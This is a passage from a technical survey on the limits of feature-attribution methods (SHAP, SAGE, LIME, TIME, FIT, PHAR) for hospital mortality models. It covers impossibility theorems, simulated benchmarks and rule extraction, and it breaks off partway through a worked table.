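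Anyone who has only this patient's scores must give the same answer for both models, and will be right about one and wrong about the other. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to any procedure that uses the scores to infer how a model behaves near a patient. In the worst case, the procedure's sensitivity and specificity add up to no more than 1, which guessing also achieves. The theorem also covers attempts to find out whether a model depends on an input it should ignore, or to tell someone which change would reverse a decision.

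The proof works by constructing such pairs of models. This requires a class of models that contains functions that agree at the patient but differ around her, a condition neural networks easily meet. Part of the baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood, so that changing the model there can keep the average the same.

The theorem concerns small changes, whereas the score of +8 correctly measures how far this patient's prediction lies above the average prediction she would get with other patients' lactate values. It is a mistake to read that difference as a slope.

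Pooling scores across patients can recover some of the missing information. The two functions have the same mean absolute SHAP value, 10.4 points, so a bar chart of these means cannot distinguish them. A dependence plot shows the difference, since the score at a lactate of 3 is −2 points under the first function and +18 under the second. The plot is reliable for this purpose if there are patients at neighbouring lactate levels and the model adds up its inputs' separate effects. If lactate interacts with other inputs, the pattern across patients may not match how any one patient's prediction would change with lactate.

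A worst-case theorem does not establish how often the problem occurs. Bilodeau and colleagues note that researchers have already observed many failures of interpretability methods in practice, but these observations do not provide a failure rate for intensive-care models.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the question and then querying the model repeatedly. To learn whether a lower lactate would reduce a patient's predicted risk, one can lower the value in her record in small steps and run the model at each step. Twenty steps take 20 runs, and the answer comes directly from the model's outputs. Broader questions require more runs because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. Testing every combination of just two values per cell in an hourly map would take $2^{816}$ runs.

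For time series, the question also has to specify which hours change. Lowering lactate only at hour 40 creates a sudden dip that may never have occurred in any patient, while lowering it from hour 38 onwards describes a patient who is recovering. The model may respond differently to these two changes.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness is too restrictive a requirement for the scores and keeps only linearity. It assigns scores to functions that equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, then adds them up to explain any continuous model. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover methods without completeness, but someone would still have to show that the scores from such a method predict how a model responds.

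### Correlated inputs and unrelated ones

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful, stable across retraining, and complete. A complete ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, with no ties.

The argument needs only two inputs, such as lactate at hour 40 and at hour 41, and equally accurate networks that differ in which of the two they rely on. A ranking faithful to each network changes order between training runs, while one that always puts hour 40 first is stable but wrong about some networks. Declaring a tie avoids both problems but leaves the ranking incomplete.

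The theorem requires only that equally good models disagree about the order, a condition known as the Rashomon property. A computer has verified every step of the proof, which is written in the language Lean. How unequal the scores become depends on the type of model. For gradient-boosted trees, the paper derives a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the attributions, where $\rho$ is the correlation. The ratio is about 5 for a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 for 0.99. A version corrected to fit experiments multiplies $\rho^2$ by a further factor.

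This condition probably holds for hourly hospital data, in which neighbouring cells are often exact copies. A ranking of single cells is therefore a poor candidate for a general rule. Reporting "lactate, hours 38 to 47" as one entry treats the ten cells as tied, which loses little information if they hold the same measurement.

Scores can also be large for inputs that have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose a skin thermometer reads too high in warm rooms, and the risk of death depends only on the patient's true temperature. A good model will use room temperature to correct the reading. Room temperature therefore gets a non-zero score, even though it is not associated with death. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and summarises proofs that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all assign them importance.

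A faithful explanation of this model has to include room temperature, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that warm rooms protect patients. The proofs show that the methods systematically attribute importance to suppressors wherever a model uses them, but not how many suppressors a typical hospital dataset contains.

### A score of zero for an input that matters

Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that an input ranked last in a bar chart of SHAP values can still matter. They constructed a function of two inputs and placed all the data points on a ring. The function varies with the first input along the ring, yet that input's SHAP value is zero at every point on it.

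This is possible because the usual SHAP software combines values from different data points. Taking the first coordinate from one point on the ring and the second from another often produces a point in the hole or outside the ring. No data exist there, so the function can take any values at those points without affecting predictions on real data.

To find suitable values, Bhattacharjee and colleagues divided the plane into a grid. SHAP values are linear in the function's values, so requiring them to be zero on the ring gives a set of linear equations. They then used a linear program to find a function that satisfied these equations and differed as much as possible between two cells with the same second input.

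Hospital data have similar gaps. Suppose a model's two inputs are a lactate value and a mask that records whether anyone measured it. Half the patients have no measurement, so the software fills in an average value. A quarter have a high measured value and a quarter have a low one. The invented model below assigns a risk to all six combinations of value and mask, although only three occur.

| Lactate value | Risk if the mask is "measured" | Risk if the mask is "not measured" |
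|---|---|---|
| High | 40% (a quarter of patients) | 0% (no patients) |
| Low | 20% (a quarter of patients) | 60% (no patients) |
| Filled-in average | 30% (no patients) | 30% (half of patients) |

The average prediction over real patients is 30%. Suppose a patient has a high measured lactate and the software reveals the lactate value first. It combines her value with other patients' masks, half of which are "not measured", and averages 40% and 0% to get 20%. This is 10 points below the average prediction, so lactate gets a credit of −10 points. If the software reveals the mask first, it combines "measured" with other patients' lactate values and gets an average of 30%. Revealing her lactate then raises the prediction to 40%, a credit of +10 points, so the two credits average zero.

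The same cancellation happens for low lactate, and for the unmeasured patients both credits are zero. Lactate therefore has a SHAP value of zero for every real patient, although the model predicts twice the risk for high values as for low ones. The mask gets all the credit, with a mean absolute score of 5 points. Yet the lactate value alone is enough to determine every real patient's prediction, so one could drop the mask. A reader of the bar chart would wrongly conclude that the model uses only whether staff measured lactate and ignores the result.

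Like the ring, this example is contrived. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not estimate how often trained models behave this way, so the proof rules out a guarantee without showing that the error is common. They mention earlier work by Slack and colleagues, who deliberately exploited the same gap to make an unfair model look fair. They also found that scientists mostly discuss the inputs with the highest scores and are careful about discarding the others.

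### What shuffling repairs

The proposed fix is to examine the combinations missing from the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define an extended distribution, in which each input keeps its own range of values but varies independently of the others. In the lactate example, this distribution includes all six cells of the table.

Their Theorem 6 states that a model ignores an input throughout the extended distribution if and only if the input's SHAP value is zero at every point in that distribution. The real patients are among these points, so an input that meets this condition can be safely discarded for them too.

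In their proof, Bhattacharjee and colleagues write the SHAP value as the difference between two averages, one over predictions with the input known and the other over predictions with it unknown. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, the two averages are equal. The second cannot depend on the input, so neither can the first. The hard part is showing that the first average determines the model completely, so that the model can be recovered from it without reintroducing the input. They do this with results from Lie theory, a branch of algebra concerned with operations whose order matters.

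Theorem 11 deals with scores that are small but not zero. Suppose a model's output lies between 0 and 1, there are $d$ inputs, and an input's mean absolute SHAP value over the extended distribution $\mu^*$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Then there is a function $g$ that doesn't use the input and satisfies

$$\int (f(x)-g(x))^2\,d\mu^*(x) < d^2\varepsilon.$$

The factor $d^2$ makes this guarantee weak when a model has many inputs. To guarantee a mean squared error below 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points, a model with 17 inputs would need a mean absolute score below about 0.0035 percentage points, and a model with 816 inputs would need one below 0.0000015 percentage points. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

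Theorem 12 extends the result to Kernel SHAP, the approximation that many researchers use in practice. The bound becomes $d^2(\varepsilon + \eta)$, where $\eta$ is the gap between the computed values and those that Kernel SHAP would reach with unlimited data. No general bound is known for how well Kernel SHAP approximates the true SHAP values, but the theorem holds even if the approximation is poor. For an hourly map, $d^2$ is 665,856, so the sampling error $\eta$ would also have to be tiny for the bound to be useful.

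In practice, the repair's one extra step is to shuffle each column of the data table separately before computing the scores, so that each row combines values from many patients. The analyst then runs Kernel SHAP on the shuffled table and averages the absolute scores. In the lactate example, with every combination in its expected proportion, exact SHAP values would average 5 points for lactate and 5 for the mask. Nobody would then discard lactate, but the mask would also look important, although it is redundant for real patients. A low score after shuffling is therefore evidence that an input is dispensable, but a high score doesn't show that real predictions need it.

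The problem for time series is inferred from how the procedure works and was not reported by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. If every variable at every hour is a column, shuffling produces records that no real patient could have. Pulse can jump impossibly, as it can with the independence shortcut, and a record can show three hours since the last lactate test when a test was done in the previous hour. The model was not trained on such records, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. Including those outputs in the average can raise or lower an input's importance for reasons unrelated to patient care.

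Real patients can also become so rare among the shuffled records that they hardly affect the average. Suppose half of the patients are on a ventilator for all 48 hours and the other half for none. After shuffling, only about one record in 140 trillion has the same status at every hour. If a model relied on an input only for such records, which include all the real ones, the input's average score over the extended distribution would still be negligible. The exact-zero theorem excludes this case, but an estimate from a few thousand shuffled rows cannot detect it.

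Shuffling a variable's whole 48-hour row together with its mask would avoid many of these problems. Each pulse curve would still come from a real patient, and each lactate value would keep its own mask. The analysis could show whether the model relies on lactate at all, but not which hours matter. The shuffling would still produce odd combinations, such as one patient's failing kidneys with another's healthy urine output.

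### Is it easier to explain one patient or all of them?

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) showed in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that whether explaining a model for every patient is harder than explaining it for one depends on the type of model. They studied sufficient reasons instead of attribution scores. A set of inputs is a sufficient reason for one patient's prediction if fixing those inputs at that patient's values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. It is a global sufficient reason if this holds for every possible patient.

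Suppose an alarm goes off only if a patient has high lactate and is on a ventilator. For a patient with neither finding, normal lactate alone guarantees that the alarm stays off, and so does not being on a ventilator. This patient therefore has two smallest sufficient reasons, each with one input. The global reason must contain both inputs, because neither input alone determines the alarm for every patient.

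Computer scientists compare such tasks by how the time they take grows with the size of the model. In polynomial time it grows like a fixed power of the size, which is usually manageable. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems nobody knows a method that fast, and most researchers believe that none exists. Problems that are complete for the class $\Sigma_2^P$ are probably harder still. For the task of finding the smallest sufficient reason, the results for one patient come from earlier work, including that of Barceló and colleagues, and Bassan and colleagues added the results for all possible patients:

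| Model | For one patient | For all possible patients |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |

With a linear classifier, software can calculate how far each of one patient's inputs could shift the total. It then keeps inputs, starting with the most influential, until the rest cannot change the outcome. A global reason must hold for every combination of input values, which leads to the computationally hard problem of deciding whether some of the weights add up to a particular sum.

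For trees and neural networks, the global task is easier because there is only one minimal global reason, whereas the number of minimal reasons for a single patient can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. To see why there is only one, suppose two different sets $S$ and $T$ each determine every prediction, and two patients agree on the inputs that belong to both sets. We can construct a third patient who matches the first on $S$ and the second on $T$. The third patient's prediction must equal both of the others, so the shared inputs alone determine the prediction, and $S$ and $T$ cannot both be minimal. Software can therefore test whether each input can be removed, one at a time and in any order, and always reach the same set. For a neural network, each test is a hard problem, but only one is needed per input.

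However, the third patient has to be possible. Bassan and colleagues allow every combination of input values, which simplifies the mathematics, as it does for SHAP, but hospital records contain only some of those combinations. If lactate is always identical at hours 40 and 41 in real patients, a third patient with different values in the two cells is impossible. Either cell can then stand in for the other, so there are two equally good minimal sets.

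The definition is also very strict because it keeps every input that could change any prediction, which for a neural network may be nearly all of them. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) therefore studies a looser version. One patient is drawn at random, then another who matches the first on the chosen inputs. The global requirement is that the model's predictions for the two patients agree with at least a set probability.

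In the alarm example, suppose the two findings are independent and each is present in half of the patients. Two random patients then get the same prediction with probability 0.625. Matching them on lactate raises this to 0.75, and matching them on both inputs raises it to 1. Matching on more inputs never lowers this global probability, but it can lower the probability for a single patient. If a patient has high lactate and no ventilator, the chance that a random patient also has no alarm is 0.75, but it falls to 0.5 among patients with high lactate.

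This difference makes the looser global version easier to compute. A program can start with all the inputs, remove one at a time, and stop when any further removal would bring the probability below the threshold. Bassan and colleagues prove that this procedure always produces a minimal global set, and that for a fixed dataset it runs in polynomial time if the model does. Finding a minimal set for one patient remains NP-hard for neural networks.

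The looser version no longer guarantees a unique set. With a threshold of 0.7, lactate alone passes in the alarm example and so does the ventilator alone, so two analysts could report different sets and both be correct. Precise measurements cause another problem in a fixed dataset. If no two patients have exactly the same temperature at hour 12, each patient matches only herself on that cell, and the predictions always agree. The temperature at hour 12 then counts as a sufficient explanation of the whole model. An analyst would have to group the values into ranges first, and the answer would depend on the ranges.

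Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) studied the computational complexity of several versions of SHAP in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. With the independence shortcut, exact SHAP values take polynomial time for decision trees and for tree ensembles that predict a number, even if the data come from a hidden Markov model, a standard model of sequences with an unobserved state. Computing exact SHAP values without the shortcut avoids impossible patients, but it is NP-hard even for a single decision tree on an ordinary dataset.

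Exact SHAP values are hard to compute for recurrent networks, even if all inputs are independent. The proof uses the fact that a patient's SHAP values add up to her prediction minus the average prediction, so anyone who could compute them all exactly could also work out the average. For a network that outputs only 0 or 1, an average of zero means that no possible input triggers an alarm, and deciding whether any input does is NP-hard.

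Marzouk and colleagues also study a global SHAP value, but they use the signed mean, so their results don't apply directly to bar charts of absolute scores. Computing the mean absolute value for a fixed group of patients takes one local calculation per patient. Exact values are therefore feasible for many tree models, while researchers generally have to rely on estimates for recurrent intensive-care networks. The hardness results are again about the worst case and don't show how large the sampling error is in a particular study. Researchers can check that by repeating the calculation with new random samples.

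## Tests on simulated data where the answer is known

The proofs show that summaries of local scores can mislead, but not how often they do. To measure an error rate, researchers need cases where they know the right answer, but hospital records don't show which inputs a network relies on. Researchers therefore generate artificial patients, decide which variables determine the outcome, and check whether a method finds them.

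*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) shows that even in simulated data, "the right answer" can mean either the inputs that determine the outcome or the inputs that influence the model's prediction. An imperfect model uses some inputs unrelated to the outcome, so a method that correctly identifies what the model uses can still be wrong about what determines the outcome.

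### Scoring inputs by lost accuracy

Permutation importance describes the whole population without scoring individual patients. An analyst shuffles one column of the data table, such as lactate, so that every patient gets another patient's value, and measures how much the model's average loss rises. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the actual outcome, for example as the squared difference.

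SAGE applies the Shapley formula to the loss. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the value of a group of inputs $S$ as the loss it saves:

$$v_f(S) = E\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - E\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr],$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $\ell$ the loss, $f_\varnothing$ the average prediction and $f_S$ the expected prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. An input's SAGE score is its Shapley value for $v_f$. The same number results from computing SHAP values for each patient's loss and averaging them with their signs. So SAGE is also an aggregate of local scores, but the scores describe the model's errors instead of its output, and their signed average does not cancel to zero.

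The difference matters when a model uses something irrelevant. Suppose that high lactate, L, raises the true risk of death from 20% to 40%, and that half of the patients have it. A model predicts a risk of 0.1 + 0.2L + 0.2N, where N is the result of a coin toss at admission. With squared loss, the three summaries are:

| Summary | L (lactate) | N (coin toss) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.10 | 0.10 |
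| Permutation importance | 0.02 | 0 |
| SAGE | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The coin toss moves the prediction as much as lactate does, so their SHAP bars are the same length. Shuffling the coin toss doesn't reduce accuracy because it is unrelated to the outcome. Its SAGE score is negative because the model would predict better without it. Mean absolute SHAP measures how much each input moves the prediction, while permutation importance and SAGE measure how much each input improves its accuracy.

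Correlated inputs complicate SAGE in the same way as SHAP, and the software usually makes the same simplifying assumption that the inputs are independent. Covert and colleagues note that the scores then reflect the model's mechanism more closely and the information in each input less closely.

### How TIME finds a variable and its hours

Sood and Craven (2022), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, extended permutation importance to time series. Their method, TIME, needs a trained model and a set of patients with known outcomes. It swaps a whole stretch of one variable between patients, so that a patient's heart rate from hour 30 to hour 48 becomes another patient's heart rate for the same hours. For variable $j$ and the window from $k_1$ to $k_2$, the importance is the average rise in loss over $M$ patients,

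$$I(f, j, [k_1,k_2]) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Bigl(\ell\bigl[y_i, f(X_i^{\text{swapped}})\bigr] - \ell\bigl[y_i, f(X_i)\bigr]\Bigr),$$

which TIME averages again over many random swaps.

TIME first swaps the variable's entire row and checks whether the loss rises. To test whether the rise could be due to chance, it calculates a p-value by counting the swaps that failed to raise the loss, adding one, and dividing by the number of swaps plus one. If 50 out of 50 swaps raise the loss, the p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Testing many variables this way would produce some false alarms, so TIME applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of false findings below a chosen level (here 10%). Only variables that pass go on to the next steps.

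For each of these, TIME searches for the longest stretch at the start of the row that the model doesn't need, and then for the longest one at the end. A stretch qualifies if swapping it increases the model's error by less than $(1-\gamma)/2$ of the increase from swapping the whole row. In the simulations γ was 0.99, which allows 0.5% on each side. TIME uses a binary search that starts with half the row, then shortens the stretch if the error rises too much and extends it otherwise. This takes about six steps for 48 hours. The important window is the part of the row left between the two stretches.

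Finally, TIME shuffles each patient's own values within the window. This leaves their average and maximum unchanged but destroys any trend, so a rise in loss means the model uses the order of the values.

### Ten variables, five of them relevant

Sood and Craven generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 artificial patients, 20 time steps and 10 variables, five of which were relevant. Their preprint of the same title (Sood and Craven, 2021) describes the construction. Random processes produced the series, and each variable had its own time window. A formula summarised the values in each relevant window, for instance by their maximum or average, and added up the summaries with random weights to determine the outcome. For this test, Sood and Craven used the true formula as the model rather than training a network, and added small contributions from the five irrelevant variables until it classified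 only 90% of patients correctly.

The competing methods treated each of the 200 cells as a separate input, and Sood and Craven averaged each variable's non-zero cell scores. Before averaging LIME's scores, they combined them across patients, using a procedure based on LIME's selection of representative cases. Power is the share of relevant variables that a method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of its findings that are wrong.

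| Method | Power | False discovery rate | Windows reported | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | 0.93 | 0.04 | 4.9 | 6 minutes |
| TIME-n | 0.92 | 0.02 | 4.8 | 6 minutes |
| Permutation of single cells | 0.84 | 0.16 | 9.3 | 25 minutes |
| SAGE | 0.81 | 0.19 | 11.1 | 4.3 hours |
| LIME, aggregated | 0.71 | 0.29 | 8.5 | 10 minutes |

The number of variables TIME reported could vary, whereas permutation, SAGE and LIME had to report exactly five, the true number. For these three methods, power and false discovery rate therefore always add up to 1. For example, getting four of the five right gives a power of 0.8 and a false discovery rate of 0.2. Picking five variables at random would average 0.5 on both. TIME-n is the fairer comparison because it reports at most five variables, and it keeps nearly all of TIME's lead over the other methods.

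Some of that lead comes from the simulation's design. Every variable has one unbroken window, as TIME assumes, so the true model has five windows. Permuting single cells measures the same rise in loss as TIME but ignores the windows, and it finds 84% of the relevant variables. When Sood and Craven added false-discovery control to the single-cell version, its power fell to 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The arithmetic of multiple testing probably explains this. If that version also used 50 shuffles, no p-value could fall below 1/51. With 200 tests, at least 40 cells would have to reach this minimum before any counted as a finding, so the method would find many cells or none.

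LIME's result is harder to interpret because the "irrelevant" variables do affect the model's output, like the coin toss. To bring accuracy down to 90%, their weights must be roughly a third as large as those of the relevant variables. Since the weights are random, an irrelevant variable will often change the prediction more than the weakest relevant one does. By a rough calculation, a method that ranked all ten variables perfectly by their effect on the output would identify only about 77% of the relevant ones. LIME explains the output, so its 71% is not far below what a faithful method could achieve. The experiment shows that aggregated LIME scores are a poor guide to which variables help predict the outcome, but not that they misdescribe the model in 29% of cases.

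### Retraining a mortality network

Sood and Craven also applied TIME to a recurrent network that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a MIMIC-III stay. The network has 76 inputs per hour, including masks. They ran TIME on 3,221 stays, and it identified 31 inputs as important. The windows for these inputs almost always covered the most recent hours, and for some inputs the order of the values mattered.

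Nobody knows the true list for this network, so Sood and Craven tested the selection indirectly. They removed the other 45 inputs, set the hours outside the windows to zero, retrained the network and evaluated it on 3,236 other stays. Its AUC was 0.835, compared with 0.838 for the original. The preprint, which uses a slightly different window setting, reports 0.836. Twenty networks retrained on 31 random inputs and windows had an average AUC of 0.801, with a standard deviation of 0.015.

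When the competing methods selected the same number of inputs and hours, LIME's selection gave 0.784, below the random average. Permuting single cells gave 0.837, and a faster version of SAGE that replaces missing inputs with their means gave 0.840. So TIME did not select more useful data than these two, but its explanation was shorter, with 31 windows compared with 101 for the SAGE version and 225 for single-cell permutation. Full SAGE did not finish in a reasonable time.

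Random selections lost only 0.037, which suggests that the inputs share much of the same information and that many different subsets would suffice. A retrained network can also use the remaining inputs differently from the original one. The check therefore shows that TIME's 31 windows contain enough information to predict death, but it is weak evidence that the original network relied on them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the related point that a good global Shapley score from SAGE does not by itself make an input a good choice for a reduced model.

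### Earlier tests of single-patient scores

An aggregate of attribution maps can't be better than the maps that go into it, and the maps were poor in the first large benchmark for time series. For *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues built 70 simulated datasets, mostly grids of 50 variables by 50 time steps filled with noise or wave-like signals. They added a constant to a known block of cells for one class and subtracted it for the other. They trained four kinds of network, including a recurrent network and a transformer, and compared ten attribution methods with random scores.

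The networks in the reported results classified more than 95% of cases correctly, yet many attribution maps were hardly better than random. The methods usually found the right time steps but not the right variables, because nearly all variables at an important time step got high scores. Averaging would not remove this error from maps of hourly hospital data. If all 17 variables get high scores whenever lactate matters, a bar chart of mean absolute scores will have 17 bars of similar length.

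Ismail and colleagues proposed a correction that scores time steps and variables separately. It blanks out one time step at a time and measures how much the whole attribution map changes, then does the same for each variable at the time steps that matter, and multiplies the two scores. For a convolutional network explained with gradients, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be 1 for a perfect map, from 0.33 to 0.40 on one dataset and from 0.23 to 0.34 on another.

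FIT, the method from *What went wrong and when?*, takes a different approach by asking why the prediction changed at a particular moment. Its score for a set of observations $x_{S,t}$ at time $t$ is

$$I(x_S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y|X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y|X_{0:t-1})\bigr) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y|X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y|X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\bigr),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term is the total change in the prediction since the previous time step, and the second is the part that remains unexplained when only $x_{S,t}$ is known. A separate model, trained on the same data, generates plausible values for the other variables.

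Suppose a patient's predicted risk jumps from 12% to 38% at hour 40. The total change, measured by KL divergence, is 0.22. If the new lactate value alone would have brought the prediction to 30%, 0.01 remains unexplained, so lactate scores 0.21. If the new blood pressure alone would have brought it to 14%, 0.18 remains unexplained, so blood pressure scores 0.04.

*What went wrong and when?* tested FIT on simulated data with three variables. In the simplest test, the outcome switched from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one variable. FIT reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.87, while replacing values with random draws from the same variable reached 0.93. In a harder test, a hidden state determined which variable mattered. FIT scored 0.17 and every other method scored 0.04 or less, but the answer key counted an observation as important only when the state changed. Gradient methods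 often identified the right variable but kept marking it for as long as the state lasted, which counted as an error. The answer key suited FIT because FIT is designed to detect moments of change.

In *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) altered the spike test so that the outcome changed only some time after the spike. FIT's score fell from 0.80 to 0.002, because the prediction doesn't change at the time of the spike and FIT therefore has no change to attribute to it. Their own method, WinIT, adds up an observation's effects on later predictions and scored 0.996, while Integrated Gradients scored about 0.4 in both versions of the test. Delayed effects are plausible in medicine, where a kidney injury can follow hours after a drop in blood pressure, but Leung and colleagues, too, designed a test that suited their method.

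### Simulations since 2025

Researchers have used newer simulations to test the evaluation methods themselves. With real records, they usually judge a map by deleting the high-scoring inputs and checking whether the prediction falls. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, tested whether this method agrees with the known answer. They hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, that covered 20% to 40% of a noisy 150-step series. They then trained two kinds of network to distinguish two versions of the pattern, one stronger or longer than the other.

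The two ways of judging the maps, by overlap with the hidden pattern and by deletion, hardly agreed, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.29 across datasets and classes. The maps scored better on overlap for the stronger or longer version in seven of eight datasets, but better on deletion for the other version in six of eight. It isn't clear which judgement is wrong. A network may detect a sudden rise in level from its edge alone, and a map that marks only the edge would then be faithful to the network but overlap poorly with the pattern.

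Tests on simulated data assume that if the hidden pattern is the only difference between the classes, an accurate model must be using it. Baer (2026) states this assumption in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for building such tests. The assumption fails if the simulation accidentally introduces another difference between the classes, such as in overall variance.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoided this assumption by measuring what the model responds to. They took drawings of birds made of removable parts and converted each outline into a series of distances from the centre. They could then remove a wing and redraw the outline to see how much the wing mattered to the model's prediction. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, RISE, a method that hides random stretches of the series, scored 0.52, LIME 0.44 and Kernel SHAP 0.007. The Kernel SHAP score is weak evidence about SHAP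 in general, because the software treated up to 1,251 time steps as separate inputs and used a very small set of reference series. The classifier was also weak, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.63.

In their test on ordinary tables, plain gradients scored an almost perfect 0.98 and Kernel SHAP scored 0.60. Here too, the definition of true importance favours one method. An input's true importance was the change in output after lowering that input by one step out of 100, which is nearly the definition of a gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem already implies that SHAP scores need not match the effects of such small changes.

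A more encouraging result for aggregated scores comes from forecasting. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) simulated series with daily, weekly and yearly cycles. The transformer's global SHAP importances came close to the true ones, except that they understated the effect of the month. The true importances were also SHAP values, computed on the formula that generated the data. Agreement therefore means that the network learned the formula fairly well, but the comparison can't detect a flaw in SHAP that affects both sets of values.

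### What artificial patients leave out

None of these simulations reproduces how clinicians order extra tests for patients who look unwell, so the gaps between simulated measurements carry no information about the outcome. TIME also requires regular, aligned series of equal length, but real hospital stays vary in length. If a model uses two separate periods, TIME reports a single window that covers both.

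The simulated data also leave out correlation between variables, which is a more serious omission. The proof that TIME's score measures a variable's association with the outcome assumes that the variables are independent. In real records, swapping values creates impossible combinations, as shuffling columns does for SHAP, and Sood and Craven warn that this can inflate the scores of correlated inputs. They suggest swapping related inputs together, which TIME allows. TIME's 4% false discovery rate was measured on data without this problem, where half of the variables were relevant, and there is no reason to expect the same rate for the mortality network's 76 inputs.

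A rule needs a direction and a threshold as well as the right variables. TIME can show that lactate between hours 30 and 48 matters and that the order of its values matters, but not whether high values raise the predicted risk or at what level they start to. The simulations scored lists of variables and maps of cells, so their error rates don't apply to such rules.

Adding a known pattern to real data brings these tests closer to real patients. *Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations* (2026) does this with industrial sales series and compares each explanation before and after the addition, so that unknown patterns in the original data do not affect the result. A hospital version could add an artificial lactate rise to records of real hospital stays. This would test whether an explanation picks up the rise in data with realistic gaps and correlations,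 but it would not test what the network had learned from the original records.

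## Methods that build rules and summaries from local explanations

A bar chart of average scores gives no thresholds and doesn't show which findings have to occur together. Since 2016, researchers have developed methods that turn local explanations into more informative summaries, such as a few typical cases, a small set of simple formulas, or if-then rules with numerical limits.

The first of these methods came with LIME. Nobody has time to read thousands of explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues proposed submodular pick, which selects a few to show. It arranges the explanations in a table, where $W_{ij}$ is the weight of input $j$ in the explanation for patient $i$, and calculates the importance of each input as

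$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}.$$

The software then picks patients one at a time, each time adding the patient whose explanation contributes the most total importance from inputs the selection doesn't yet include.

Suppose the explanations for patients A and B both contain lactate and blood pressure, and the explanation for patient C contains only urine output. If lactate and blood pressure are the most important inputs, the software picks A first and then C, because B adds no new input. It would do the same if high lactate raised the predicted risk for A and lowered it for B, since it checks only whether an input has a weight. A reader who saw only A and C could wrongly conclude that high lactate only raises the predicted risk.

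With submodular pick, the reader has to generalise from the chosen cases. In 2018, Pedreschi and colleagues proposed automating this step by finding a logical rule for each case and then combining the rules into a simpler global set. Setzu and colleagues took a similar approach in 2021 with GLocalX, which merges local rules. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki point out in *EXPLAINREDUCE* (2025) that GLocalX works only for classification and only with explanations that are already rules. LORE can produce such rules. It generates artificial neighbours of a case, has the model classify them, and fits a decision tree to the results. The branch that contains the case becomes its rule.

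*Global Aggregations of Local Explanations* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) kept the scores from local explanations and compared formulas for combining them. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) reports that the best of these formulas for two classes differed from the best for more than two.

### From scores to an interval rule

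*Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) describes PHAR, a method that turns SHAP or LIME scores into rules with numerical limits. We can illustrate it with the 71-year-old woman who has a lactate of 4.6 and a predicted risk of 38%. PHAR requires a model that assigns classes, so we assume her hospital's software raises an alarm whenever the predicted risk exceeds 30%.

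PHAR first discards cells with small scores. The cutoff is a percentile of the absolute scores in the training data. Suppose the cutoff is 5 points, and at hour 40 her lactate has a score of 12 points, her systolic blood pressure 8 and her heart rate 1. If all her other scores are small too, PHAR keeps only the lactate and blood pressure cells from that hour.

PHAR then randomly varies the remaining values together, within a fixed distance of the patient's values, and runs the model on each altered copy. Suppose her lactate is 4.6 and PHAR varies it by up to 2, while her blood pressure is 88 and PHAR varies it by up to 15. If the alarm persists as long as lactate stays above 3.8 and blood pressure does not exceed 96, the rule is "if lactate at hour 40 is above 3.8 and at most 6.6, and blood pressure at hour 40 is above 73 and at most 96, the model raises an alarm".

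Two of these four limits come from the model. The other two, 6.6 and 73, are just the ends of the range the software tried, so a patient with a lactate of 9 falls outside the rule even though the model would very probably raise an alarm for her.

Finally, PHAR evaluates the rule on test patients. If $S(R)$ is the set of test patients who meet the condition of rule $R$, $N$ is the number of test patients, $f(x)$ is the model's class for patient $x$ and $c$ is the class in the rule, then

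$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|S(R)|}{N}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{|\{x \in S(R) : f(x) = c\}|}{|S(R)|}.$$

Eight invented test patients show how this works:

| Patient | Lactate | Blood pressure | Meets the condition | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 95 | yes | no alarm |
| 2 | 5.0 | 84 | yes | alarm |
| 3 | 5.9 | 78 | yes | alarm |
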